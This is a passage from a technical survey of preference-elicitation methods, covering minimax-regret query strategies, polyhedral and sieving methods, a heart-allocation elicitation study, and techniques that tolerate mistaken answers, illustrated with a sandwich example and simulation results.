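Braziunas and Boutilier later extended the current-solution strategy to questions about small groups of attributes. They score each possible bound query by how much it could reduce regret. The score is half the parameter's gap multiplied by how strongly that parameter affects the difference between the recommended option and its rival, so a wide gap matters little if the two options barely differ in that respect.

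In 20 simulations of a car-rental problem with 378 parameters, most of the strategies tested cut the regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the two studies modelled utility differently.

The exception was a strategy that relied on comparisons of small groups of attributes. These comparisons are easier to answer than gambles, and they worked very well for about the first ten questions, but then progress slowed. Only strategies that also included gambles over whole cars reduced the regret to zero. This suggests starting with easy comparisons and saving the harder questions for customers who want a strict guarantee.

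### Polyhedral methods

Halving the largest gap belongs to a family of polyhedral methods that market researchers use to learn what customers want. These methods choose products to compare so that either answer rules out a large part of the polytope of feasible weights. When each parameter has separate bounds, the polytope is a box, and halving the largest gap cuts the box in half across its longest side.

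Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, credit the polyhedral method to Toubia and colleagues and describe an ellipsoidal version by Sauré and Vielma, designed for people who often make mistakes in their answers.

The 2006 experiments show that cutting the polytope evenly is a poor strategy for choosing one product from a known menu. It makes more sense when the menu isn't known yet. A company designing a new car wants to know how customers value features that no existing car combines, so it may benefit from questions that wouldn't help someone choose a rental car.

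Zhang and colleagues adapt the method to people who don't follow expected utility theory by using cumulative prospect theory. Its S-shaped value function describes how people feel about gains and losses from a reference point, and its distortion functions describe how they treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.

The standard gamble can give wrong bounds when people distort probabilities. When someone prefers ham to the 60% gamble from the earlier example, the program sets 0.6 as the lower bound on ham's utility. But if this person treats a 60% chance as 50%, their answer only shows that ham's utility is above 0.5. The program would then wrongly rule out a true utility of 0.55.

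Zhang and colleagues therefore learn the value function and the distortion functions together. They approximate each function with straight segments and describe it by a list of numbers, one for the rise along each segment. A polyhedral method can then narrow the set of possible lists.

Prospect theory is difficult to handle because it multiplies values by distorted probabilities, and a constraint on the product of two unknowns isn't linear. Four specially structured types of query avoid this problem because their answers give linear constraints. The program first estimates the distortion functions and the separate parts of the value function for gains and losses. It then uses the estimated distortions to design questions about the value function as a whole.

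Their goal is to calculate how much capital would make a risky financial position acceptable under the worst value and distortion functions still in the set. They use a worst-case rule other than minimax regret, and tested it on simulated answers. Their work shows that a program can keep a set of possible preferences without assuming that people treat probabilities correctly, although it then has more to learn.

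### Recommending and asking at the same time

An online shop usually shows several products at once, and the customer's choice among them reveals something about their preferences. The shop wants to show the products the customer is most likely to want, and also the ones whose comparison would reveal the most. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) prove in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that the same products can do both when the shop plans only one question ahead.

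The setwise max regret measures how good a set of products is as a recommendation, assuming the customer takes the best one in the set. It is the most by which that product could fall short of the best product available. Offering only cheese and duck, for example, has a setwise max regret of 0.57. The worst case is a customer with w₁ = 9/14, who values cheese and duck at 6.43 each and ham at 7. No other pair of sandwiches has a setwise max regret below 2.

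They judge the same set as a question by the highest minimax regret that could remain after the customer answers. The table compares three possible first questions for the sandwiches.

| First question | Regret after the first option is chosen | Regret after the second option is chosen | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or duck? | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Ham or duck? | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cheese or ham? | 0 | 2 | 2 |

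The best pair to recommend is therefore also the best question to ask, and the value is 0.57 in both cases.

Once the customer has chosen a product from the set, the program can recommend that product, so the regret after the answer is never more than the setwise max regret.

Second, for any question, the program's recommendations after each possible answer form a new set. Any utility function the customer might have is consistent with one of the answers, and the recommendation for that answer falls short by no more than the worst-case regret after the question. The setwise max regret of the new set is therefore no higher than this worst-case regret. So the best possible set and the best possible question have the same value, and the best set is itself a best question.

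The second step can also improve a question. Suppose the program starts with the current-solution query, "ham or duck?". It would recommend cheese if the answer were "ham" and duck if the answer were "duck". Replacing each sandwich with the resulting recommendation gives "cheese or duck?", which is the best question. Viappiani and Boutilier call this kind of local search "query iteration". When it starts from the current-solution query, the resulting question is guaranteed to be at least as good as the original by the worst-case measure.

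Viappiani and Boutilier had shown the same result for a Bayesian program in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010). For that program, the best set is the one from which the customer's choice has the highest expected utility. Under the even prior, the best pair is again cheese and duck, with an expected utility of 7.89, the same as after the best Bayesian question in the first section, "cheese or duck?"

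The result is useful because finding a good set of products is usually easier than evaluating every possible question. But it only concerns the next question. Starting with "cheese or duck?" always leaves a regret of 0.57, so proving which sandwich is best always takes a second question. Starting with "ham or duck?" takes one question if the customer's w₁ is above 0.7, and two otherwise. A program with a regret threshold of 0.6 should therefore start with "cheese or duck?", while one that must reach zero regret does better with "ham or duck?", provided it breaks the later tie in favour of ham. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) considers how to plan several questions together.

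### When there are too many solutions to compare

Minimax regret is hardest to compute when each option is the solution to a difficult problem. A delivery company might want a route through 300 cities that balances time, fuel, tolls and other factors. Even if its preferences were known exactly, finding the best route would require specialised software.

Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, combine the current-solution strategy with a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidates, mixes and randomly changes them, and selects the most promising. Each candidate in RIGA is a set of preference weights, together with a good solution for those weights. The algorithm works as follows:

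1. Find the corners of the set of feasible weights, and use existing software to find a good solution for each.
2. Create new weights by averaging pairs of existing ones and making random changes, and find a good solution for each of these.
3. Ask current-solution queries about the solutions in the population until their minimax regret is below the threshold.
4. Keep the recommended solution and those most similar to it, then return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

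The person only compares complete routes, so they never have to judge part of a route without knowing the rest. In a small example with six cities and three kinds of cost, two questions were enough to choose among 17 routes, none of which was beaten on every cost by another.

Benabbou and colleagues also tested RIGA on knapsack problems, where the task was to choose the best 50 of 100 items according to several criteria. They averaged the results over 50 runs with simulated answers. With five criteria and a threshold of zero, RIGA used about 43 questions and its solution was 0.09% short of the best. Raising the threshold to 0.3 cut the number of questions to 14 and increased the shortfall to only 0.21%, so most of the 43 questions had gone into removing a very small remaining loss.

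They also tried mixing the solutions directly instead of the weights, as an ordinary genetic algorithm would. This took about 33 questions, but the average shortfall was 5.39%. Unlike new weights, which lead to solutions that are good for somebody, combining parts of two good solutions may produce one that doesn't suit anyone.

The number of questions also depends on how flexible the utility function is. RIGA needed 50 questions when Benabbou and colleagues let the weights apply to groups of criteria, so that two criteria could reinforce or offset each other. It needed about seven when the weights depended only on how the five scores ranked, from worst to best. In the second case, the program also started with the constraint that the weights rose or fell steadily with rank, which ruled out most of the possibilities before the first question.

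RIGA gives up the regret guarantee in exchange for speed. It computes minimax regret only over the solutions in its population, so the adversary can't choose a rival that the search hasn't found. A regret of zero means the recommended solution is the best in the population, but a better one may exist outside it. This is why the average shortfall was still 0.09% when the threshold was zero.

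## What the regret bound guarantees

A program that recommends an option can also report its max regret, which limits how much the person could lose by accepting. Let x be the recommended option and u* the person's true utility function. If u* is in the feasible set U, then for every available option y:

u*(y) − u*(x) ≤ MR(x, U)

This follows from the definition of max regret, because u* is one of the functions in U that the adversary could pick. In the sandwich example, ham has a max regret of 3 before the person answers anything, so no one given ham can lose more than 3 points. Someone with w₁ = 0.9 values duck at 9 and ham at 7, so they lose 2 points.

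The inequality applies to every option, whichever rule picked it. A Bayesian who recommends cheese under the even prior could add that the customer might lose up to 5 points by choosing it. Boutilier and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods typically can't provide such a bound. One reason is that many of them allow for mistaken answers. Under the logistic response model, an answer makes some utility functions less probable but never rules any out, so the set of possible functions never shrinks.

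### Expected loss under any prior

The proof uses no prior, so people who disagree about the prior can all accept the bound. The bound also applies to expected loss. Suppose a prior p gives probability only to utility functions in U. The loss from choosing x is at most MR(x, U) under each of these functions, so the expected loss under p is also at most MR(x, U).

The table shows this for ham under the three priors from the first section. The middle column compares ham with what the person would get if the program had their exact weight. The last column compares ham with the sandwich that is best under that prior.

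| Prior on w₁ | Expected loss compared with knowing w₁ | Expected loss compared with the prior's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Even, 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Flavour, 0.5 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Price, 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All of these are far below 3, so the limit is pessimistic in these cases. However, no smaller limit would hold for every prior, because someone certain that w₁ = 1 would expect to lose exactly 3 points with ham.

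### Why the limit never rises

Adam and Destercke prove that max regret can't go up as the person answers questions. If an answer shrinks U to a smaller set U′, then:

- PMR(x, y, U′) ≤ PMR(x, y, U)
- MR(x, U′) ≤ MR(x, U)
- MMR(U′) ≤ MMR(U)

The first line holds because every utility function in U′ was already in U. The other two follow because max regret is a maximum, and minimax regret a minimum, of numbers that have not risen. The menu has to stay the same throughout.

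The person's actual loss can still go up. Suppose their true weight is 0.65, which makes ham the best sandwich. The program starts with ham, so the actual loss is zero, although the limit is 3. It asks "ham or duck?", and the person correctly answers "ham". As we saw in the previous section, the program then switches to cheese, with a limit of 0.8. Cheese is worth 6.4 to this person and ham is worth 7, so the actual loss has risen from 0 to 0.6. If the program had to stop there, the question would have left this person with a worse sandwich, even though it lowered the limit.

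### The conditions

The limit on the loss is guaranteed only if the true utility function is in U. Adam and Destercke note that this assumes the person never makes a mistake and the program is searching the right family of utility functions. If either assumption is false, the true function may be outside U, and the actual loss can then exceed the reported max regret. In that case, the limit on expected loss still holds for any prior confined to U, but such a prior gives the true function zero probability.

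Max regret still never rises under either failure, since that only requires U to shrink. The failures are therefore hard to notice, because the reported regret can keep falling towards zero after a wrong answer has removed the true utility function from U.

The utility functions in U also need to share a scale, because rescaling one of them changes its regrets but not the preferences it represents. Without a shared scale, the inequality still holds in the units of whichever version of u* is in U, but a regret of 3 points means different things under different functions. There is then no good reason to choose the option with the smallest max regret, or to stop at a particular threshold τ.

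Mismatched scales are a bigger problem when utility is a sum of terms. If the program measures the engine term in dollars and the luggage term on a scale from 0 to 10, the sum of their regrets doesn't bound anything. Boutilier and colleagues therefore require the terms to be calibrated against one another.

### How many answers are enough

None of this tells us how long the questioning will take. For the strategy of halving the largest gap, Boutilier and colleagues prove a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the utility function has n unknown parameters. The span of a term is the largest gap between the bounds of any parameter in it, and m is the total of these spans. To bring minimax regret down to ε, the strategy needs at most

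n × log₂(m/ε)

questions. The proof has three steps:

1. Minimax regret is at most m. Take the option with the highest upper bound on its utility, and call that bound h. Its lower bound is at least h − m, and no rival can be worth more than h. Its max regret is therefore at most m, and the minimax regret can't be higher.
2. Every n questions cut the largest gap at least in half. The strategy always halves whichever gap is largest. Once it has halved a parameter's gap, it doesn't return to that parameter while any other gap is more than half the original largest gap. So one question per parameter is enough.
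3. After k rounds of n questions, the total span is at most m/2ᵏ. This reaches ε when k = log₂(m/ε).

The third step can fail when the gaps start out unequal. Suppose one term has two parameters with gaps of 4 each and another term has a single parameter with a gap of 1, so that m is 5. The strategy spends its first three questions on the first term and reduces its gaps to 2 and 1. The total span is now 3, which is more than half of 5. The step is valid if all the gaps start out equal or if each term has only one parameter. In other cases, replacing m with the number of terms times the largest gap makes the formula safe.

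Under the formula, each halving of the limit takes n answers, so the number of answers grows slowly with the precision required but quickly with the size of the model. The car-rental problem has 150 parameters, so each halving takes 150 answers. Reducing regret from 18% to 2% takes a little over three halvings, or about 475 answers, even if m starts no higher than the actual regret. The current-solution strategy achieved the same reduction with 80 answers.

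The formula is pessimistic mainly because, like the strategy, it does not account for which products exist. Boutilier and colleagues note that a tighter version would add up the gaps only for available combinations of features.

In the worst case, though, the formula can't be improved. This is when utility is a sum with one term per attribute, every parameter has the same gap, and every combination of attributes is available. The program then can't skip any parameter, because the adversary can use all of them. It also may never reach a regret of exactly zero. If someone is indifferent between red and blue cars, for example, the bounds for the two colours will keep narrowing around the same number but always overlap.

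### Limits known before and after asking

The formula n × log₂(m/ε) is an ex ante limit on the number of questions, which means we know it before asking any. Max regret is an ex post limit on the loss, which we only know after asking them, because the program calculates it from the answers.

The current-solution strategy gives a limit on the loss whenever it stops, but it does not guarantee when the regret will be low enough. An answer can leave the regret unchanged, and many such answers can come in a row. This matters when a survey designer has to tell participants how long the survey will take. For a single customer who can leave at any time, a limit known only after the questions stop is often enough.

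### The heart-transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted both kinds of guarantee for the preferences they elicited and then used to design a better heart-allocation policy. In each question, participants compared two hypothetical policies by their results on six outcomes, and they could also answer that the two were too close to choose between.

They assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each scaled from 0 to 1. They justified this by proving that the problem is intractable under the much weaker assumption that people only prefer more of each good outcome. Under that assumption, finding the best result for even two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

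Their method has two phases. The first, a polyhedral method, asks up to 30 questions. The program finds a central point in the set of weights that fit the answers so far. It then constructs two profiles of outcomes that would be tied at that point and that differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. Either answer cuts the set through its centre. This works quickly at first but can stall, and there is no limit, known in advance, on how many questions it might need.

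The second phase, called sieving, adapts a 2026 algorithm by Cohen-Addad and colleagues. It starts from a fine grid of millions of profiles, all scaled to have length 1. Among profiles of the same length, the one a person likes best has outcomes in the same proportions as their weights, so finding their favourite profile also reveals their weights. The program repeats these steps until few profiles are left:

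1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining profiles.
2. Ask the person enough comparison queries to sort the sample from best to worst.
3. Remove every profile that the sorted order, combined with the answers from the first phase, shows can't beat the best one in the sample.

On average, each round of sieving removes at least half of the remaining profiles. The person then directly compares the profiles that are left and picks the best.

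With d outcomes and a target accuracy of ε, the expected number of questions in the sieving phase grows no faster than d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d log(1/ε)). Any method that always succeeds needs at least a constant times d × log(1/ε) questions. This is because each question has three possible answers, so Q questions can distinguish at most 3^Q weight vectors, and the number the program must distinguish grows like (1/ε)^(d−1).

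The upper limit is an ex ante guarantee, but it is of limited use to a survey designer because it is an average over the program's random choices and leaves out a constant factor. If we set that factor to 1 and use natural logarithms, the formula gives over 900 questions for six outcomes and an accuracy of 0.05.

In simulations with those settings, the method did far better than the bound guarantees. Sieving alone took over 100 questions at the stricter accuracy targets, and the first phase alone took up to about 50. Combining them took fewer questions than either, and fewer than a minimax-regret method that Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields developed for auctions in 2004. The combined method performed about as well as a nearly optimal method by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, but its error was 30% lower when the simulated answers were noisy.

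### What the participants' answers showed

Zilberstein and colleagues recruited participants from academic communities, and 26 of them finished. More than half had doctorates. They answered 17 to 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. A guarantee about how much information the program will have after 40 answers is of limited use if nearly half of participants leave before then.

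Each participant who finished also answered ten random test questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% after excluding the ones that were too close to call. Many of the remaining misses were off by no more than 0.1 in utility, and counting those as correct raised the accuracy from 80.0% to 93.6%.

The remaining 6.4% are a sign that the conditions of the guarantee did not fully hold. Two profiles of length 1 with no negative scores are at most √2 apart, so an error of 0.05 in the weights can shift a comparison between them by at most 0.07. If everyone had answered correctly and their utilities had been exact weighted sums, the weights should have matched every clear preference within the tolerance of 0.1.

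More flexible models did not help, however. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which predicted at most 79.2% of this group's test answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. A sample of 13 people is weak evidence, but the result suggests that participants' mistakes and inconsistency explain at least some of the misses.

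The researchers then averaged the participants' weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly, by imitating the allocations that would have been best in hindsight for January to March 2019. They tested it in a simulation using real patient and donor records from the rest of that year. The table compares it with current US policy, a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years, and an ideal policy with perfect foresight.

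| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
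| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | – | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the ideal utility | – | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The optimised policy beats current policy on everything except distance. But most of the improvement didn't depend on the 40 elicitation questions, because the greedy policy reaches 92% without the elicited weights. Those weights mainly improved fairness, raising the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities from 60.8% under the greedy policy to 66.2%. The utilities in the table are based on the elicited weights, so we can't use them to judge whether the participants would endorse the resulting policy.

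### Why low regret doesn't carry over to a new menu

Zilberstein and colleagues avoided ordinary minimax regret because the set of possible transplant policies changes with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice. Low regret on one set of policies shows that the program has enough information to choose from that set, but not that it has learned the utility function.

In the sandwich example, if the person answers "duck" to "ham or duck?", w₁ is between 0.7 and 1, and duck has a max regret of zero. Now suppose the shop adds a prawn sandwich with 9 for flavour and 5 for cheapness, which is worth 5 + 4w₁. At w₁ = 0.7, prawn is worth 7.8 and duck is worth 7. At w₁ = 1, prawn is worth 9 and duck is worth 10. The minimax regret rises from 0 to 0.8, even though the person's answer was correct and their values haven't changed. The program hadn't asked where w₁ fell between 0.7 and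 1 because duck was the best choice on the original menu anywhere in that range.

The remedy that Zilberstein and colleagues describe is to calculate regret over every possible profile of length 1 instead of over the current menu. They also scale each set of weights to length 1, so that each set is a direction. A person with weights u then likes the profile u best, and gets a utility of 1 from it. If the program recommends the profile û instead, the person loses 1 minus the utility of û under u. For directions of length 1, this loss equals half the squared distance between û and u. The max regret is therefore:

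MR(û, U) = ½ × (largest distance from û to any u in U)²

On this enlarged menu, regret can be low only if the program has estimated the weights accurately. To get within ε of the true weights, the program has to reduce the regret to ε²/2, which is 0.00125 for an accuracy of 0.05. After the answer "duck", the sandwich program's minimax regret by this measure is still 0.020, or 16 times that target.

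Once the program has reached its target, it can pick the option from any later menu that is best under its estimated weights, and the person will lose at most ε times the distance between that option and the truly best one. This guarantee only covers menus whose options can be described by the same outcomes. If the transplant system later had to consider the cost of each operation, the participants' answers would give no information about how much weight to put on cost.

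Learning the weights this precisely also requires asking questions whose answers won't change the current choice, which the current-solution strategy was designed to avoid. The extra questions are worth asking for a transplant system that will revise its policy repeatedly, but probably not for someone renting a car once.

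## Wrong answers and wrong utility models

One wrong answer can make the reported regret false. Suppose a person has w₁ = 0.9, so they value duck at 9 points, fish at 7.6, ham at 7 and cheese at 5.4. The program starts by recommending ham and asks "ham or duck?" The person isn't paying attention and says "ham". The program then limits w₁ to at most 0.7, switches its recommendation to cheese, and asks "cheese or ham?" The person correctly says "ham", which means that w₁ is at least 0.5. Ham is the best sandwich at every weight from 0.5 to 0.7, so the program recommends it and reports a max regret of zero. The person's actual regret is 2 points, because they value duck at 9 and ham at 7.

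The program can't detect the mistake, because the two answers are consistent with each other. The current-solution strategy only asks questions to which either answer fits the earlier ones, so a strict program that uses it can never detect a mistake. The question "fish or ham?" would have exposed this one, because the person would have said "fish", which means that w₁ is at least 0.75 and contradicts their first answer. But fish is never the best sandwich, so a program looking for the best one doesn't need to ask about it.

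### Giving each answer a confidence level

Adam and Destercke solve this by no longer treating answers as certain. They use possibility theory, which extends ordinary sets by letting things belong to a set to some degree. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each answer a confidence level α, from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainly right). The person can state it, perhaps by choosing a phrase such as "fairly sure", or the analyst can fix one level for every answer.
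2. For each answer, give every weight a possibility. Weights that agree with the answer get 1, and the others get 1 − α.
3. Combine the answers, for example by multiplying the possibilities.
4. Recommend the option with the lowest averaged regret, as defined below.

Let a₁ = 1, and let a₂ > … > aₙ be the other possibilities that occur. Let Eᵢ be the set of weights whose possibility is at least aᵢ. These sets are nested, and each is at least as large as the one before. The averaged regret of option x is:

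(a₁ − a₂) × MR(x, E₁) + (a₂ − a₃) × MR(x, E₂) + … + aₙ × MR(x, Eₙ)

If every answer has a confidence of 1, this is ordinary max regret. Much as before, the program asks the person to compare the recommended option with the rival that causes the most averaged regret.

Suppose the person's two answers, "ham" over duck and "ham" over cheese, each have a confidence of 0.7. The weights from 0.5 to 0.7 are consistent with both answers and have a possibility of 1. Every other weight contradicts one answer and has a possibility of 0.3. Ham's max regret is 0 on the first set and 3 on the full range, so its averaged regret is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Ham is still the recommendation, but a program with a threshold below 0.9 would now continue. Its next question would be "ham or duck?" again, which would give the person a chance to correct the mistake.

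If they now say "duck", every weight contradicts at least one answer (apart from exactly 0.7, where ham and duck tie). The highest possibility is therefore 0.3. Adam and Destercke measure inconsistency as 1 minus the highest possibility, which is 0.7 here. This measure is zero when some weight is consistent with every answer. Anything higher means either the person made a mistake or the family of utility functions is wrong.

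If every answer and the family of utility models are correct, the true weight lies in all the nested sets, so the averaged regret is an upper limit on the person's loss. This limit is never lower than the strict method's limit for the same answers, and it never rises as more answers come in.

After a mistake, the averaged regret no longer limits how much the person can lose. Ham's averaged regret was 0.9 while the person was losing 2 points. After the contradictory answer "duck", fish has the lowest averaged regret, at 0.87, but this person would lose 1.4 points by choosing it. The 0.87 is so low partly because no weight has a possibility of 1 any more, and the method counts the regret over an empty set as zero. Only the maximum regret over the full range of weights is still a limit after any mistake. For ham, that maximum is 3, the same as before the first question.

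An earlier version of this method used belief functions, which divide a total mass of 1 among sets of weights. *A generic belief function model to handle multi-criteria preferences* (Destercke, 2017) used them to represent uncertain answers, and *Preference Elicitation with Uncertainty* (Guillot and Destercke, 2019) applied them to regret. An answer puts a mass of α on the weights that agree with it and leaves 1 − α on the full set of weights. To combine two answers, the program intersects their sets and multiplies the masses.

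In the sandwich example, this puts 0.49 on the weights from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.21 on those from 0 to 0.7, 0.21 on those from 0.5 to 1, and 0.09 on the full range. Averaging ham's max regret over these sets gives 1.32, compared with 0.9 under the possibilistic method. Any mass on the empty set is a sign of inconsistency. But each answer can double the number of sets, whereas the possibilistic method has fewer sets and can reuse calculations because its sets are nested.

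### How much the confidence levels helped in simulations

Adam and Destercke ran 200 simulations, each with 30 options that had random scores from 0 to 1 on four criteria. The simulated person answered correctly 70% of the time and at random 30% of the time. A random choice between two options is right about half the time, so roughly 15% of the answers were wrong. A run ended after 15 questions, or earlier if the averaged regret reached zero or the program detected an inconsistency.

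| Confidence level | Average actual loss | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
| 1 (strict method) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |

A confidence level of 0.7 cut the average loss by more than half. The benefit of 0.9 is less certain because its interval overlaps the strict method's. In some runs, the program detected an inconsistency by the third question.

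The tolerant programs could stop when they detected a contradiction, while the strict one had to carry on and collect more wrong answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from stopping early and how much from the cautious recommendations. Adam and Destercke didn't try to correct the contradictions they found, which a real service would probably want to do.

The confidence level doesn't seem to need to be set precisely. Destercke's conference talk *Uncertainty in preference modelling* (2026) presents 100 simulations in which the right level was again 0.7. Setting it at 0.9 did limited damage, and setting it at 0.5 slowed progress slightly. All of these results come from simulated answers rather than real users.

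### Deciding which answers to discard

Loïc Adam's PhD thesis, "Learning Preferences under Severe Uncertainty" (2024), describes two ways for a program to continue after it finds a contradiction in the answers. It can find the maximal coherent subsets, which are groups of consistent answers that would become inconsistent if any other answer were added. Or it can assume that a certain number of the answers are right, without deciding which.

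In the sandwich example, the person said "ham" over duck, "ham" over cheese, and then "duck" over ham. These answers have two maximal coherent subsets. The first two answers make ham the best sandwich, and the last two make duck the best. The subsets are the same size, so the program needs something else to choose between them, such as the person's confidence. If the person was surer the second time they compared ham and duck, the program should recommend duck.

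Destercke compares these repairs in 100 simulations with 20 answers each. Keeping the most certain coherent subset gave an average loss of 0.046, compared with 0.130 for assuming that a fixed number of answers were right and 0.233 for a naive correction. If the program had known which coherent subset was best, the loss would have been only 0.007, so confidence levels are a useful but far from perfect guide to which answers are wrong. The method may also be slow with many answers, because listing every maximal coherent subset is NP-hard (Adam and Destercke 2022, *Repair preference elicitation*), meaning that no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

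A faster repair is to discard every answer whose confidence is no higher than the measured inconsistency. Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2025), in *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l'inférence sur une base*, prove that linear programming can do this efficiently when each answer is a linear constraint on the weights. However, this repair can also discard good answers, a problem known as the drowning effect. Suppose the person's first two answers have a confidence of 0.7 and the last has 0.9. Gaudillier and colleagues combine answers by taking the lowest possibility instead of multiplying, which gives an inconsistency of 0.7. The program then discards both earlier answers, even though choosing ham over cheese doesn't conflict with choosing duck over ham.

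Another rule accepts any conclusion supported by some consistent group of answers. This avoids the drowning effect, but checking whether such a group exists is NP-complete, and different groups can support opposite conclusions.

It might be easier to ask the person. Destercke outlines a dialogue in which the program shows which answers led to its recommendation, and the person can withdraw one. Someone who said "ham" by accident would probably notice the mistake when told that they preferred ham to duck. This work has only just started, and how to test it with users is one of the open questions he lists.

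### Counting mistakes

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that tolerates errors without asking for confidence levels or a prior. The program draws a random sample of weight vectors, typically 4,000. For each vector w, it counts how many of the person's answers would be mistakes if w were the person's true weights. It then keeps every vector whose count is within k of the lowest count in the sample. The program stops when all the kept vectors agree on the best option, which is equivalent to that option having a max regret of zero over them.

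Escamocher and colleagues mostly set k to 2. In the sandwich example, after the person has chosen ham over duck and over cheese, the weights from 0.5 to 0.7 have no mistakes and all the others have one. Every weight therefore stays in the set, and the program keeps asking questions.

The method works because a wrong weight vector w usually accumulates mistakes faster than the true one. Suppose the person answers wrongly with probability ρ, and consider only the questions on which w and the true weights imply different answers. Each correct answer adds one to w's mistake count, and each wrong answer adds one to the true weights' count. After K such questions, w is expected to have K(1 − 2ρ) more mistakes than the true weights, with a standard deviation of 2√(Kρ(1 − ρ)). If ρ is 0.1 and K is 10, the expected gap is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.9. In that case, w would still be within 2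 mistakes of the true weights only if the gap were more than three standard deviations below its expected value.

Both of Escamocher and colleagues' methods for choosing questions start with the vectors that have the fewest mistakes. In one, the program asks about the two options that are best for the most vectors. In the other, it looks for the question that divides the vectors most evenly, which takes longer to calculate. Because both methods count vectors, the random sample influences which questions the program asks, somewhat as a prior would. Escamocher and colleagues think the exact distribution of the sample matters little as long as it leaves no large gaps.

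They prove that the probability of recommending the best option approaches 1 as k grows. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The sample contains a vector that would give the same answers as the true weights.
- The person's mistakes are independent, and the probability of a mistake on any question stays below some limit that is itself below one half.
- If the program never stops, it asks every possible question infinitely often.

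The first assumption is strong, as the paper acknowledges. The second fails if the person always makes the same mistake, for example because they think a high cheapness score means a high price, and asking them again won't help.

The result is also much weaker for the values of k that a program would use. With N sampled vectors, the proof limits the probability of a wrong recommendation to

N × λᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − λ), where λ = exp(−2(½ − ρ)²)

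For 4,000 vectors and an error rate of 10%, this limit falls below 5% only when k reaches 39. When k is 2, the limit is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and the case for using a small k has to come from experiments.

### The comparison with Bayesian and minimax-regret programs

Escamocher and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 options, each the best for some weights. For each number of criteria from three to six, they simulated 100 people who gave wrong answers 10% of the time. The Bayesian program was Viappiani and Boutilier's. Ranges in the table cover all four numbers of criteria.

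| Method | Questions, three criteria | Questions, six criteria | Seconds per question | Best option recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake counting, two most popular options | 10.7 | 35.9 | 0.04 | 97–100% |
| Mistake counting, most even division | 11.6 | 28.4 | 0.3–4.8 | 99–100% |
| Bayesian | 12.1 | 35.9 | 2.6–5.5 | 97–100% |
| Minimax regret | 4.6 | 16.7 | 3.4–4.1 | 28–60% |

Mistake counting was about as accurate as the Bayesian method and needed a similar number of questions. Its simpler version was roughly 70 to 140 times faster, which matters to an online service with many customers. It also needed about 16 seconds of preparation for each menu, but the program can do this in advance.

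Minimax regret stopped much sooner and usually recommended the wrong option. But only the best of 1,000 options counted as correct, and the results don't show how much utility people lost when they got a different one. With so many options, some of the wrong recommendations may have been nearly as good as the best.

Mistake counting becomes less reliable as people make more mistakes. With four criteria, 10,000 sampled vectors and k still at 2, the method found the best option in every run at error rates up to 15%, in 94% of runs at 20%, and in 88% at 25%. Escamocher and colleagues suggest a larger k for people who make more mistakes, but the program doesn't have a person's error rate in advance.

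A Bayesian program handles mistakes through its response model, and a program with several priors can update each one the same way. In *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression*, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2019) start from a prior over the weights, choose questions that minimise expected regret, and revise the distribution after each answer until they are confident enough in a recommendation. Their method also works for utility functions more complex than a weighted sum.

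Adam and Destercke object that Bayesian updating hides contradictions. After each answer, the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, however badly the answers fit together. The criticism is fair if the program discards the total the probabilities had before rescaling. But that total is the answer's probability under the model, so a program could record it and use a run of low values as a warning.

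### What tolerance costs

Tolerating mistakes keeps more utility functions in the set, so the program needs more questions to settle on an option. With six criteria, mistake counting needed 28 to 36 questions on average, compared with 17 for minimax regret.

People who never make mistakes also have to answer the extra questions. Escamocher and colleagues show that if n options could still be the best and the person answers perfectly, their program asks at most (n − 1)(k + 1) questions. Three of the four sandwiches can be the best, so the limit is two questions if k is 0 and six if k is 2, because the program then drops an option only after it has lost three times.

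The possibilistic method has a similar drawback. After the person has chosen ham over duck and ham over cheese, the strict program gives a regret of zero, while the possibilistic one gives 0.9. If the threshold is 0.5, the person would have to answer both questions again even if the first answers were right, which would reduce the averaged regret to 0.69 and then 0.27.

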